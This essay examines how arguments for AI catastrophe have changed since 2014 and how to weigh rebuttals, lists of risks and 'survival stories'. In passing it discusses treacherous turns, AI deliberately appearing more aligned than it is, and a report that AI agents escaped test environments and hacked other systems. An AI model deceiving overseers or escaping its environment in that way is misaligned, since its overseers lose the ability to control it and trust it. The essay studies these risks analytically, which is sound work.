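The same problem affects judgements about a person's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues from Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes that people should defer less to his present estimates. Its author admits that how the examples were found affects how representative they are. The author had been reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to understand the community's history, and came away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's record. That is better than setting out to find mistakes, but readers still need to know how often Yudkowsky was right.

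If a successful rebuttal should lower confidence, a failed one should raise it. *The failure of counterarguments argument* considers whether weak objections to AI risk are a reason to believe in the risk. One commenter agreed that the objections seemed poor and that this was some evidence for the danger, but added that people tend to find objections to their strong beliefs unconvincing, which limits how much anyone can conclude from the objections seeming weak.

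### Counting the same support twice

A person can hear many good objections without losing any confidence, because each one reminds them of their reasons for the original belief. Yudkowsky describes this mistake in *One Argument Against An Army*, using an example in which Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of directing meteors at its cities. The meteors fell near the Sylvanian border, the Sylvanian stock market was unusually active beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance".

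Someone objects that Sylvania would be risking trade worth billions. A believer recites the three clues and decides that three arguments outweigh one. When someone else objects that Sylvania doesn't have a space programme, the believer recites the same three clues and dismisses that objection too. After a hundred such exchanges, the believer is more certain than ever. The believer also states the clues more strongly when repeating them. By the second reply, Sylvania's investors "knew it" and the ambassador "came right out and admitted it".

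The believer had already counted the three clues before the first objection. Suppose she started at 50% and each clue has a likelihood ratio of 3, which brings her to odds of 27 to 1, or 96.4%. If each objection has a ratio of 1/2, her credence should fall to 93.1% after the first, 87.1% after the second and 45.8% after the fifth. After the first objection, she can truthfully say that Sylvania is still probably guilty, but she can't stay at 96.4%. If she then counts the three clues again, she goes up to 99.7%. Yudkowsky compares this to a scientist who gets no significant result from 50 subjects and counts all the data twice. The believer's mistake is worse, because she counts only the favourable evidence again.

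People can easily make a similar mistake with a disjunctive case. When a critic refutes one of ten routes, the defender replies that nine remain. When another critic refutes a different route, the defender says the same thing. Each reply sounds right to someone who has heard only that critic. After ten critics, no routes are left, although the defender never seemed to lose an argument. If the defender had kept count, the total probability would have fallen from 40.1% to 37.0%, 33.7%, 30.2% and eventually to zero.

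Repeating old arguments is reasonable if the listener hasn't heard them or has forgotten them. Critics can also count the same argument twice. For example, someone who has already lowered her estimate of the risk because AI may improve gradually shouldn't lower it again whenever another person makes the same point.

### Repair or progress?

Scientists often change their assumptions to save a theory, and they are sometimes right to do so. To tell when, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judges a series of theories instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that such a series has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, astronomers were right to keep Copernicus's theory when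 one of its predictions seemed to fail. The theory, published in 1543, implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves around the sun, but nobody detected the shift until 1838.

For Lakatos, a change to a theory is *theoretically progressive* if the new version predicts some unexpected fact that the old one didn't, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions also come true. He calls a series of versions *degenerating* if it doesn't meet both conditions. His standard example is Marxism, which predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained the failures afterwards in ways that Lakatos thought served only to protect the theory.

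Gershman (2018) contrasts two attempts to save a theory in physics after a failed prediction. Le Verrier and Adams saved Newton's theory of gravity by assuming that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found Neptune. FitzGerald and Lorentz tried to save the theory that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. They assumed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to explain why Michelson and Morley's experiments seemed to contradict the theory. Of the two assumptions, only the unknown planet gave astronomers something new to look for.

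Suppose critics show that AI is unlikely to improve in one sudden jump. A defender might reply that developers will still give AI systems goals they didn't intend, and that signs of this will appear in weak systems well before dangerous ones exist. Researchers can test this new prediction. Another defender might reply that the danger will appear only in systems more powerful than any that exist. This may be true, but it protects the conclusion without giving a sceptic any new reason to accept it.

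The founders of Mechanize called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. On Lakatos's view, being hard to refute doesn't make the central claim bad, since the hard core of a good theory is hard to refute too. It would be more damaging if each new story predicted nothing that the last one hadn't. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because Lakatos accepted that a degenerating series of theories can recover.

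A conclusion can also survive because its meaning has changed. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) notes that people increasingly talk about "humanity losing control of its future" instead of an AI quickly killing everyone. He finds the phrase ambiguous, because in one sense humanity has never controlled its future. Nobody decided, for example, that farming would replace hunting and gathering. One clearer version of the worry is that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives. Garfinkel says this could happen even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend. A good argument for that outcome still can't replace a refuted argument for human extinction. Ngo's warning assumes that the conclusion has stayed the same, so readers should check whether it has.

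### Does it matter which came first?

Lakatos gave theories credit for successful predictions, but an argument added after a rebuttal often explains facts that everyone already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls explaining known facts accommodation, and gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person correctly predicts the results of 99 coin tosses, then predicts heads on the hundredth. Another watches the same 99 tosses, recites the results and also predicts heads. Only the first person seems to have a reliable method, so only that person's last prediction is convincing.

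Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads throughout. It then hardly matters whether someone predicted the sequence or watched it, because anyone can see the pattern that connects the results. By analogy, the timing of a new argument should matter less to readers who can see how it follows from the rest of the case.

Other philosophers doubt that timing ever matters in itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who calculates a class's average test score from the students' results. The answer fits the data because it was calculated from them, but it is still correct.

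Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a problem only when people don't guard against *overfitting*. A theory flexible enough to match every measurement will also match the random errors in them, so it will predict new measurements badly. In their example, Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Penny's success suggests that she didn't overfit, but Annie may have.

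But if readers can examine the two theories, they can measure the risk directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed:

log P(data, given the best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parts in the model. With natural logarithms, each extra adjustable part improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. If readers can calculate both scores, it no longer matters that Penny predicted the data and Annie accommodated it.

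Nobody can calculate such a score for most arguments about AI, but a reader can still count the assumptions an author has added and check whether each explains anything besides the objection it answers. Readers who can judge this for themselves have little reason to care when the argument appeared. It reassures other readers if the author made the argument before critics raised the objection it answers. Dai's reply to Ngo is therefore most useful to people who can't assess the arguments directly.

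A repaired case also keeps the support it had before. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) considers a hypothesis that correctly predicted many observations before its author modified it to fit one more. If only predictions counted, the improved version would have no support, while the original would keep all of its support despite fitting the facts less well. Dellsén also finds one advantage in accommodation (fitting a hypothesis to known data), because nobody can have faked or adjusted data to support a hypothesis they hadn't thought of yet. An argument based on reports of AI misbehaviour that predate it therefore avoids one suspicion that a test designed by its supporters might raise, although its author may still have chosen the reports selectively.

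### Learning from critics

Authors often add an argument because a critic asked a question. If somebody asks how AI could be dangerous when progress is gradual, the obvious reply is an argument about gradual progress, which the author may have had no reason to write before. An honest author who answers ten objections will publish a reply after each one, and someone determined to defend the conclusion might do the same. Readers can learn more from whether the author ever lowers an estimate after a good objection.

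Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics shows how people can learn from a counterexample. Leonhard Euler conjectured that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. An ordinary cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula works. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, so the result is 4. In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, one student demands that the others give up the conjecture. They could save it by declaring that hollow solids don't count, but it would then cover fewer cases. A better response is to use the counterexample to find a better theory, by looking for a more general rule that also covers solids with holes.

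New arguments for AI risk can improve on old ones in the same way, such as by dropping an assumption that critics showed to be doubtful. But if that assumption made catastrophe more likely, the estimated probability of catastrophe should still fall. For example, an argument that works with either fast or slow AI progress is less open to criticism than one that needs fast progress, but slow progress may give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

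Some researchers have changed their conclusion along with their reasons. An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, summarises conversations AI Impacts had with four researchers. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments, thought sudden jumps in AI progress unlikely, and were more optimistic about solving the problem in the future. This counts against the idea that people in the field would keep the same conclusion regardless of whether their arguments held up. The conversations don't show how common such optimism was, because AI Impacts chose these researchers for being optimistic.

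### Worries that nobody can settle

Garfinkel has another explanation for why a worry might outlast the arguments for it. He thinks people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones hardest to analyse. When they first hear of a possible threat, it may be reasonable to give it roughly a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. In about 90% of cases, understanding the threat much better would make them less worried. Climate researchers can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, while people who study misaligned AI have had to rely more on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the single example of human evolution.

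Suppose there are twenty possible threats, each with a probability of 10%, and researchers can fully analyse only ten of them. On average, nine of those ten fall to 1% and one rises to 91%. If it didn't rise that far, the original 10% would have been too high. The other ten stay at 10%. Eleven threats then have a probability of at least 10%, and ten of those are the ones nobody can analyse, even though they started out no more likely than the rest.

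Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. A threat with a probability of 10% deserves more attention than one that has fallen to 1%, even if better analysis would probably lower the 10% estimate too. But his examples of present-day AI were systems that played video games, and researchers can now study far more capable ones. As they learn more, leaving an estimate unchanged becomes harder to justify.

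This kind of worry can survive the loss of an argument because it never depended on that argument, but it doesn't justify keeping the same probability. If someone starts at 10% and three arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 each raise her probability to 75%, she has to return to 10% when critics show that all three are worthless.

The starting point can therefore matter more than any of the arguments. Garfinkel notices that some very worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if the probability should be high unless evidence lowers it. He starts from a low probability and wants arguments that would raise it. Three arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would take one person from 50% to 96% and another from 1% to 21%. If critics then refuted all three, the first person would return to 50% and the second to 1%, even if they agreed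 about every rebuttal. The second person might think the first is ignoring the critics and see any new argument from her as an excuse. But her remaining worry comes from her starting point, so refuting the new argument wouldn't remove it.

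## How have the lists of AI risks changed since 2014?

Ngo and Dai disagreed about how far the reasons for worrying about AI had changed. Published lists of risks are a partial record of those reasons. The lists range from four broad categories to 43 numbered items, and they serve different purposes. Comparing their lengths is therefore less useful than tracing particular assumptions from one list to the next, especially the assumption that AI will become powerful in one sudden jump.

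### The sudden jump

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most detailed early version of the case for AI catastrophe. Adamczewski, who studied these arguments while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, picks out three features of the book: the danger comes from AI systems whose goals don't match humanity's, a single system gains its abilities in a sudden jump, or *discontinuity*, instead of gradually, and an existential catastrophe is a likely result.

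The jump supports this conclusion in several ways. It lets one AI get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it leaves people no chance to learn alignment by trial and error on weaker systems. It also allows a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to attack. If AI improved gradually, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught, so people would know about this kind of deception before any system could succeed at it.

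*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, May 2019) reports that newer arguments no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and that some no longer relied on misalignment either. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. They argued that if such systems spread through the economy, human values would slowly lose their influence, even without a jump. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value, none of which requires a misaligned AI.

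The conclusion became weaker too. Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the harm they described would count as an existential catastrophe, and Adamczewski thinks the other dangers are rarely that large. The newer arguments were also less detailed. A reader in 2019 therefore had more arguments to consider than in 2014, but several supported a more modest claim.

Commenters on Adamczewski's essay thought the history was more complicated than a move from worries about sudden AI growth to worries about gradual growth. One early worry, whether an AI's values would stay the same while it rewrote itself, never depended on sudden growth. The newer worry about arms races makes most sense if people expect a sudden jump that rewards whoever gets there first. Another commenter thought that many people whose arguments relied on a jump had always considered it less than 50% likely, and worried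 about it because the result would be so bad.

An example with invented figures shows how such a person should revise her estimate when the arguments change. She gives a jump a 30% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% with a jump and 5% without one, so her overall estimate is 18.5%. If critics persuade her that a jump has only a 10% chance, her estimate falls to 9.5%. A new argument about gradual progress might then lead her to raise the 5% to 10%, which brings her estimate to 14%. To get back to 18.5%, she would have to put the chance of catastrophe without a jump at 15%, three times her original figure.

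### Seven versions of the case

In March 2019, Wei Dai spent a couple of hours writing down every source of AI risk he could think of. The resulting list, Dai and Kokotajlo's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), began with 26 items and grew to 35 by August 2021 through dated additions. Daniel Kokotajlo became its co-author when he offered to keep it up to date. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that avoiding every item would eliminate most of the existential risk, as far as anyone could tell. The entries range from broad ones, such as poor global coordination, to very specific ones, such as a programmer accidentally putting a minus sign in front of the formula for an AI's goals.

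Yudkowsky (2022) lists 43 items in *AGI ruin*. He had tried several times to write a well-organised list, but readers had different reasons for expecting humanity to survive and each wanted theirs answered first, so he published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead. The first nine items explain why humanity has to align a dangerously powerful AI at the first attempt. The next 27 describe technical difficulties and proposals that he expects to fail, and the last seven criticise the field of AI safety and its lack of a plan.

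Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, April 2023) reduces the case to ten points because Yudkowsky's list was long and emphasised specific technical problems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) introduced the subject to a wide audience in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and proposed safeguards for each of their four categories of risk. Misaligned AI is only one of the four. Another is accidents inside organisations, which they compare to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

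Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?" They sort the scenarios into five categories by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI or no one.

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki described seven pathways to catastrophe: failing infrastructure, cyber attacks, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, political destabilisation and concentration of power. They also considered how these might combine.

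| Date | Authors | Purpose | Items | Added, weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom | Argue that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe | One main argument | Starting point for this comparison |
| 2019–2021 | Dai and Kokotajlo | Record every known source of risk | 26, later 35 | Added philosophical mistakes, extortion between AIs and gradual loss of influence; made a sudden jump one possible cause among many |
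| 2022 | Yudkowsky | Answer reasons for expecting survival | 43 | Added objections to particular alignment proposals; kept fast gains in ability; left out misuse and gradual loss of influence |
| 2023 | Bensinger, for MIRI | Explain the basics briefly | 10 | Kept AI quickly overtaking humans; dropped much of the technical detail |
| 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Introduce the risks and suggest safeguards | 4 categories | Added accidents inside organisations; made misaligned AI one category of four |
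| 2025 | Critch and Tsimerman | Explain how AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans | 5 categories | Sorted risks by who intends to kill; left out falling birth rates and futures in which people survive without power |
| 2026 | Sienicki and Sienicki | Find what each pathway requires and what could block it | 7 pathways, plus combinations | Added failure to recover afterwards; treated a sudden jump as unnecessary |

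Some authors still expect a sudden jump in ability, or something close to it. Yudkowsky still thought in 2022 that fast gains in ability were likely, and that they could break many safeguards at about the same time. Bensinger expects the first AI with general scientific ability to overtake humans "immediately (or very quickly)". Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, write that even smooth progress can place growing demands on safeguards. Some people in the field now argue for AI risk without relying on a jump, but there is no agreement to abandon the idea.

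Most of these lists have different authors, so comparing them can't show how many people changed their minds. If ten researchers all rely on one argument and twenty newcomers join them who rely on another, the share using the first argument falls from 100% to a third, even though nobody has given it up. Comparing lists can't reveal an author's motives either, because someone who had just noticed a new danger could add the same item as someone looking for anything that would support the conclusion.

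The dated notes on Dai and Kokotajlo's list are more informative because they record where some items came from. Commenters suggested three of the four items added in June 2019, and Dai thought of the fourth after publishing. In total, the notes record nine additions, no deletions, and no case of a critic refuting an earlier item.

One of the nine is about "commitment races", in which agents hurry to make binding threats or promises before their rivals do. Kokotajlo had said at the start that two existing items mostly covered this problem, but that it might be worth including anyway because Dai didn't mind overlap. He added it in February 2020 and noted that it overlapped significantly with three other items. This made the list longer, but anyone who had already considered those items had little reason to become more worried.

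### Catalogues and arguments

A catalogue like Dai's is meant to be complete, so it improves as it grows. One commenter suggested an entry for "something we haven't thought of". Another thought people could already imagine about a hundred ways for AI to fail.

Dai hoped to draw attention to how AI risk is disjunctive, but he warned that some of his items were causes or subcategories of others. Six of the 35 are worded as closely related to other items. Cheap computing power, for instance, is listed as something that could lead to "one or more of the above". Dai usually gave a source of risk its own number when he wanted to make it more noticeable. This helps someone checking a plan for gaps, but it could also inflate the estimate of someone who judges each item separately, as with the doctors and their lists of diagnoses. Years later, Kokotajlo thought the list should become something else,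 perhaps "a gigantic venn diagram".

In the same discussion, a commenter compared designing a separate safeguard for each listed danger to overfitting, because safeguards made to match known dangers may fail against an unknown one. A simple measure that prevents several listed dangers at once is more likely to prevent unlisted ones too.

Critch and Tsimerman's categories are complete for a different reason. Any killing is either intentional or unintentional, and their four kinds of intender are meant to cover every intentional case. That leaves nothing for a sixth category to contain, so nobody can accuse them of adding one whenever a critic refutes another. But the same categories would also cover every possible extinction involving refrigerators, so their completeness doesn't show that any kind of extinction is likely. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that saying humanity must prevent all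 five is a tautology.

Hendrycks and colleagues also make clear that the possible catastrophes they list shouldn't be added together. Some are more likely than others, and some are incompatible with each other. They include them because risk managers ask in advance what could go wrong.

Yudkowsky's list consists of arguments against what he considers false reasons for hope, so its length depends largely on how many such reasons people have offered him. If optimists had proposed twice as many alignment schemes, he could have written many more items without the danger being any greater. The importance of refuting one of his replies therefore depends on the reason for hope that it answers. Refuting it would be excellent news if the scheme he rejected could align AI by itself, but if that scheme solved only one of several necessary problems, the others would remain.

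Most of the 43 items also depend on the premise that people must succeed at the first critical attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that nearly all of the real danger comes from this. He thinks that with unlimited attempts, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Showing that early failures would be survivable would therefore weaken far more of *AGI Ruin* than refuting ten of its technical points. Yudkowsky is certain that some of his analysis is mistaken, though he doesn't expect the mistakes to be reassuring.

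Bensinger shortens the case further, putting its core in a single tweet. He argues that AI will far exceed human scientific ability, which will give it a decisive advantage; that people are not on track to know how to aim it at the goals they intend; and that an AI with other goals will tend to seek control of all resources. He also calls AI disaster disjunctive, because he sees many paths to it. But the central argument is conjunctive, because it needs all three claims in the tweet. The same case can take up 43 items, ten items or one tweet, which is a good reason not to judge it by its length.

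### Refinement or replacement?

People sometimes use a list of risks as an argument. In a 2020 discussion of Trammell's essay on why people who know an argument tend to believe it, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, wrote that he had studied the main arguments for AI risk and was still sceptical. Another participant asked whether he had considered every source of risk on Dai's list and still thought the total risk was not very large.

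Barnett replied that one objection applied to most of the list. If AI improves gradually, each danger will first appear in a small, survivable form, and people will learn from it. Others doubted that people would learn in time, since deceptive systems might be hard to detect and correct in a fast-moving, competitive industry. So their dispute depended less on the long list than on an assumption most of its items shared, that people would not learn to handle the dangers in time.

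Barnett also thought the change in arguments counted against the old ones. If the arguments in *Superintelligence* had been sound, he reasoned, later researchers would have refined them rather than making different ones. His opponents questioned both parts of this reasoning. One disputed case was *inner alignment*, the problem that an AI trained on the right goal may still end up pursuing another. Barnett called it a refinement, because it divides the old problem of giving an AI the right values into two levels. A critic called it a separate problem, because a project could solve either level and still fail at the other.

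Adding inner alignment to the list should raise someone's estimate of the risk if she had assumed that an AI would adopt whatever goal people trained it on, because her estimate left out a way to fail. If she had already counted every way an AI could end up with the wrong goal, dividing the problem in two shouldn't change her estimate.

Barnett's better example of a replacement was one of Christiano's scenarios, in which humanity loses its influence slowly and without a dramatic attack. He didn't think Bostrom had anything like it in mind. But it is hard to say how far the field has moved from Bostrom's premises, because readers of his book disagree about what they were. Barnett remembered it as mostly about one project taking over the world. Another reader didn't recall it relying on a discontinuity, only predicting extremely fast progress once AI could do everything humans can.

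The participants also disagreed about what to infer from the arrival of new authors. When someone suggested that different people were writing, not that the original authors had changed their minds, Barnett answered that the newcomers would have repeated the old arguments if they had found them convincing. The absence of the old arguments is some evidence that the newcomers were unconvinced, but not much, because researchers have little reason to publish an argument that someone else has already made. They will tend to write about new problems even if they accept all the old ones.

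Researchers can also stop studying a topic for practical reasons, so its disappearance doesn't necessarily mean that critics have refuted it. By 2020, few people outside MIRI were studying AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Barnett distinguished between accepting that a problem exists in theory and believing that anyone can make progress on it now. Another participant thought that some ideas, such as treating an AI as the maximiser of a single numerical score, might have been necessary steps even if researchers later found them inadequate.

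In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel examines the content of the old arguments more closely. He objects to the inference that because most possible goals would lead a capable AI to seek power, the AIs that people build will probably do so. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but aeroplanes don't fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Whether AIs are likely to seek power similarly depends on whether the process that produces them tends to select harmless designs.

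Bensinger's 2023 list includes the step that Garfinkel's objection shows to be necessary. His second point is that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out. His third is that present methods are on track to produce systems that resemble such random plans more than the plans of brilliant humans. Without the third point, the second would be open to the same objection as the argument about aeroplane windows. Bensinger may not have had Garfinkel in mind, but he stated the premise explicitly, which gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

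Garfinkel's other main objection is to the classic examples' suggestion that a machine will misunderstand what people want because nobody can state it precisely. AI systems learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody could write down exact rules for those either. Yudkowsky's 2022 list relies more on what Ngo called the target loading problem, which is that an AI could understand human preferences and still not care about them. Ngo's list had included this problem in 2019, so Yudkowsky didn't invent it as a fallback after Garfinkel's interview.

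Garfinkel mostly disagreed with the arguments that people had worked out in detail, and the ones he found more plausible existed largely as a few recent blog posts. He wasn't comfortable with millions of dollars and many careers depending on those posts, although he supported further growth of the field. Carlsmith's 2021 report partly answered this complaint. It sets out its argument at length, and none of its six premises requires a sudden jump.

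### Where three additions came from

Both critics and new authors contributed to the arguments about gradual *takeoff*, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Robin Hanson had disputed that takeoff would be sudden in a debate with Yudkowsky and again in a review of Bostrom's book. Christiano also rejected a sudden takeoff but supplied one of the best-known arguments for worrying anyway, so he was not rescuing a refuted premise of his own.

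In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano points out that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and easily. An AI can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which succeed. It can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can check the result quickly. More powerful AI could therefore make companies and governments much better at persuading people or making them feel certain, without making them equally good at finding out what is true, and this could happen quickly or slowly.

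One objection is that people would notice the problem early and fix it. A reader of Adamczewski's essay replied that people may keep using a system with slightly wrong goals if it is useful enough at a low level of ability, and that fixing it may not be easy. The same reader still expected humanity to manage, mostly from a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems. Another reader was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less sure about faster ones. This second reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries banned AI research and others sped it up. Dropping the sudden jump from the argument replaces one uncertain premise with another, about how well people respond to warnings.

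*Gradual disempowerment* is a newer name for a danger that was already on the lists, though new authors have added detail. Critch and Tsimerman credit a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues with the idea that humanity might slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture. But Dai's original 2019 list included a gradual loss of influence by humans who can't compete with AI, and Sotala had described a gradual takeover before that. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from the next one.

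Including this danger can change the conclusion as well as the list of routes to it. Critch and Tsimerman give gradual disempowerment only a line among related works because they are concerned with killing, but their story of unintentional extinction begins with it. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then replace farming because they are a more profitable use of the land, and most of the remaining humans starve.

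Sienicki and Sienicki instead count permanent disempowerment as a disaster in itself, even if people go on living comfortably. A transfer of decisions to machines qualifies only if humanity has also lost every realistic means of taking back control. A probability for this outcome can't be used as a probability for extinction.

The third addition, misbehaviour by real AI systems, came from observation. Bostrom could only imagine an AI that hid its intentions or escaped, but Yudkowsky and Soares could cite real incidents to support their theory of alien drives. In December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

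These incidents are evidence about an old route to catastrophe, so a list shouldn't present them as a new one. Sotala's "classic takeover" included an AI escaping to the internet, and Yudkowsky's list mentions systems that gain unauthorised access to it. Nobody invented the scenario to fit the incidents, but they support only one step of it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence, and escaping a test environment doesn't show that an agent could stay free, gain power or defeat attempts to stop it.

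The same incidents also confirm something that sceptics predicted. Garfinkel said in 2020 that if progress was gradual, people would probably see minor versions of safety problems before extreme ones. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a 20% credence to AI being dangerous with warnings, 20% to its being dangerous without them, and 60% to its being safe. She thinks that escapes with limited damage have a 60% chance of happening in the first case, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. After she learns that such escapes have happened, her credence in danger rises from 40% to 73%, and the share of that danger that comes with warnings rises from half to three quarters. She should be more worried than before, but also more inclined to think that people will have some chance to react.

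How much comfort she should take depends on which problems the warnings miss. Yudkowsky's list gives the example of an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about as early as the average problem of superintelligence, around half of the problems will appear only after it. Barnett expected a small disaster to set a precedent for better safety standards. The Commission's planned investigations are roughly the kind of response he had in mind, but they concern failures that have already appeared, and a safeguard against those may not work against later ones.

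## Do long lists of reasons for optimism pass the same tests?

The most explicit disjunctive case for survival comes from three philosophers who consider the danger serious. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways:

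- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI powerful enough.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. They needn't be kind, since indifference would do.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

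Any one of these survival stories is enough to prevent disaster. The philosophers picture the four stories as layers of Swiss cheese, and disaster has to pass through a hole in every layer. The probability of doom is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The table gives their main calculations. Each percentage is the chance that a layer works if all the layers before it have failed.

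| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly presents this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34.4% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of only 2.9. It also gives a probability of doom between 24% and 81% for chances of 5% to 25% per layer, but the lower figure should be 31.6%. Both errors make the disagreement look wider than it is.

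"Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. Carlsmith's estimate covered only the years up to 2070, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

If the moderate optimist drops one layer, the technical plateau, the probability of doom doubles to 12.5%. That layer has become harder to defend, because Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes continued exponential improvement in AI, and perhaps a recent acceleration as AI starts to speed up its own development.

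### When the layers share a weakness

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier layers have failed. As with Trump's six stages, people tend to judge each layer on its own. Suppose a technical plateau has a 50% chance, and humanity is equally likely to handle AI well or badly. Each of the other three layers has a 90% chance of working if humanity handles AI well and a 10% chance if it handles AI badly. Every layer then has a 50% chance overall, and someone who treats them as independent again gets a 6.25% probability of doom. The correct probability is 18.25%, because once one of these three layers has failed, humanity is probably handling AI badly and the others will probably fail too.

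Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", but later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Competition between developers seems to threaten three of the four stories. It makes a ban hard to agree on and leads companies to replace harmless but useless systems with ones they can exploit. It also tempts them to trade a little control over a system for much more power.

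One layer can also make another less likely to work. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is prevented, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight has made a cultural plateau less likely. If failures of oversight often provoked bans while there was still time, the probability of doom would be lower than the one calculated from the separate figures. The paper's counterexample is cars, which kill over a million people a year and haven't been banned.

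The number of layers also matters. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth layer for "other survival stories" and gives it a 20% chance, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 5%. An optimist can make doom look as improbable as she likes by adding more stories and giving each a middling chance, which is the multiple-stage fallacy again.

### Four lists written to reassure

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who names eleven arguments against Bostrom's case. Five are reasons to doubt that anyone could raise an AI's intelligence very far or fast. For example, an AI may be as interconnected as a human brain, and a surgeon can't find the part of his brain that is good at surgery and improve it by operating on it repeatedly. Three are reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power. Cegłowski's examples include that Stephen Hawking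 couldn't talk an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. Two are reasons to doubt that an AI would want to take over. Here he cites the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft.

The remaining argument, "Slavic pessimism", is that people can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam, so they won't manage to give a self-improving AI stable values. This may be a good argument against relying on that plan for safety, but if such an AI is possible at all, the argument is a reason to worry.

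Cegłowski adds ten "outside" arguments about the people who believe in the danger, for instance that their belief works like a religion and encourages surveillance. Most of these would be about equally true whether or not AI is dangerous, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. They may still give someone reason to trust her own conviction less, which is how Cegłowski uses them. He suggests that someone persuaded by visitors in funny robes that a UFO is coming should take the robes into account.

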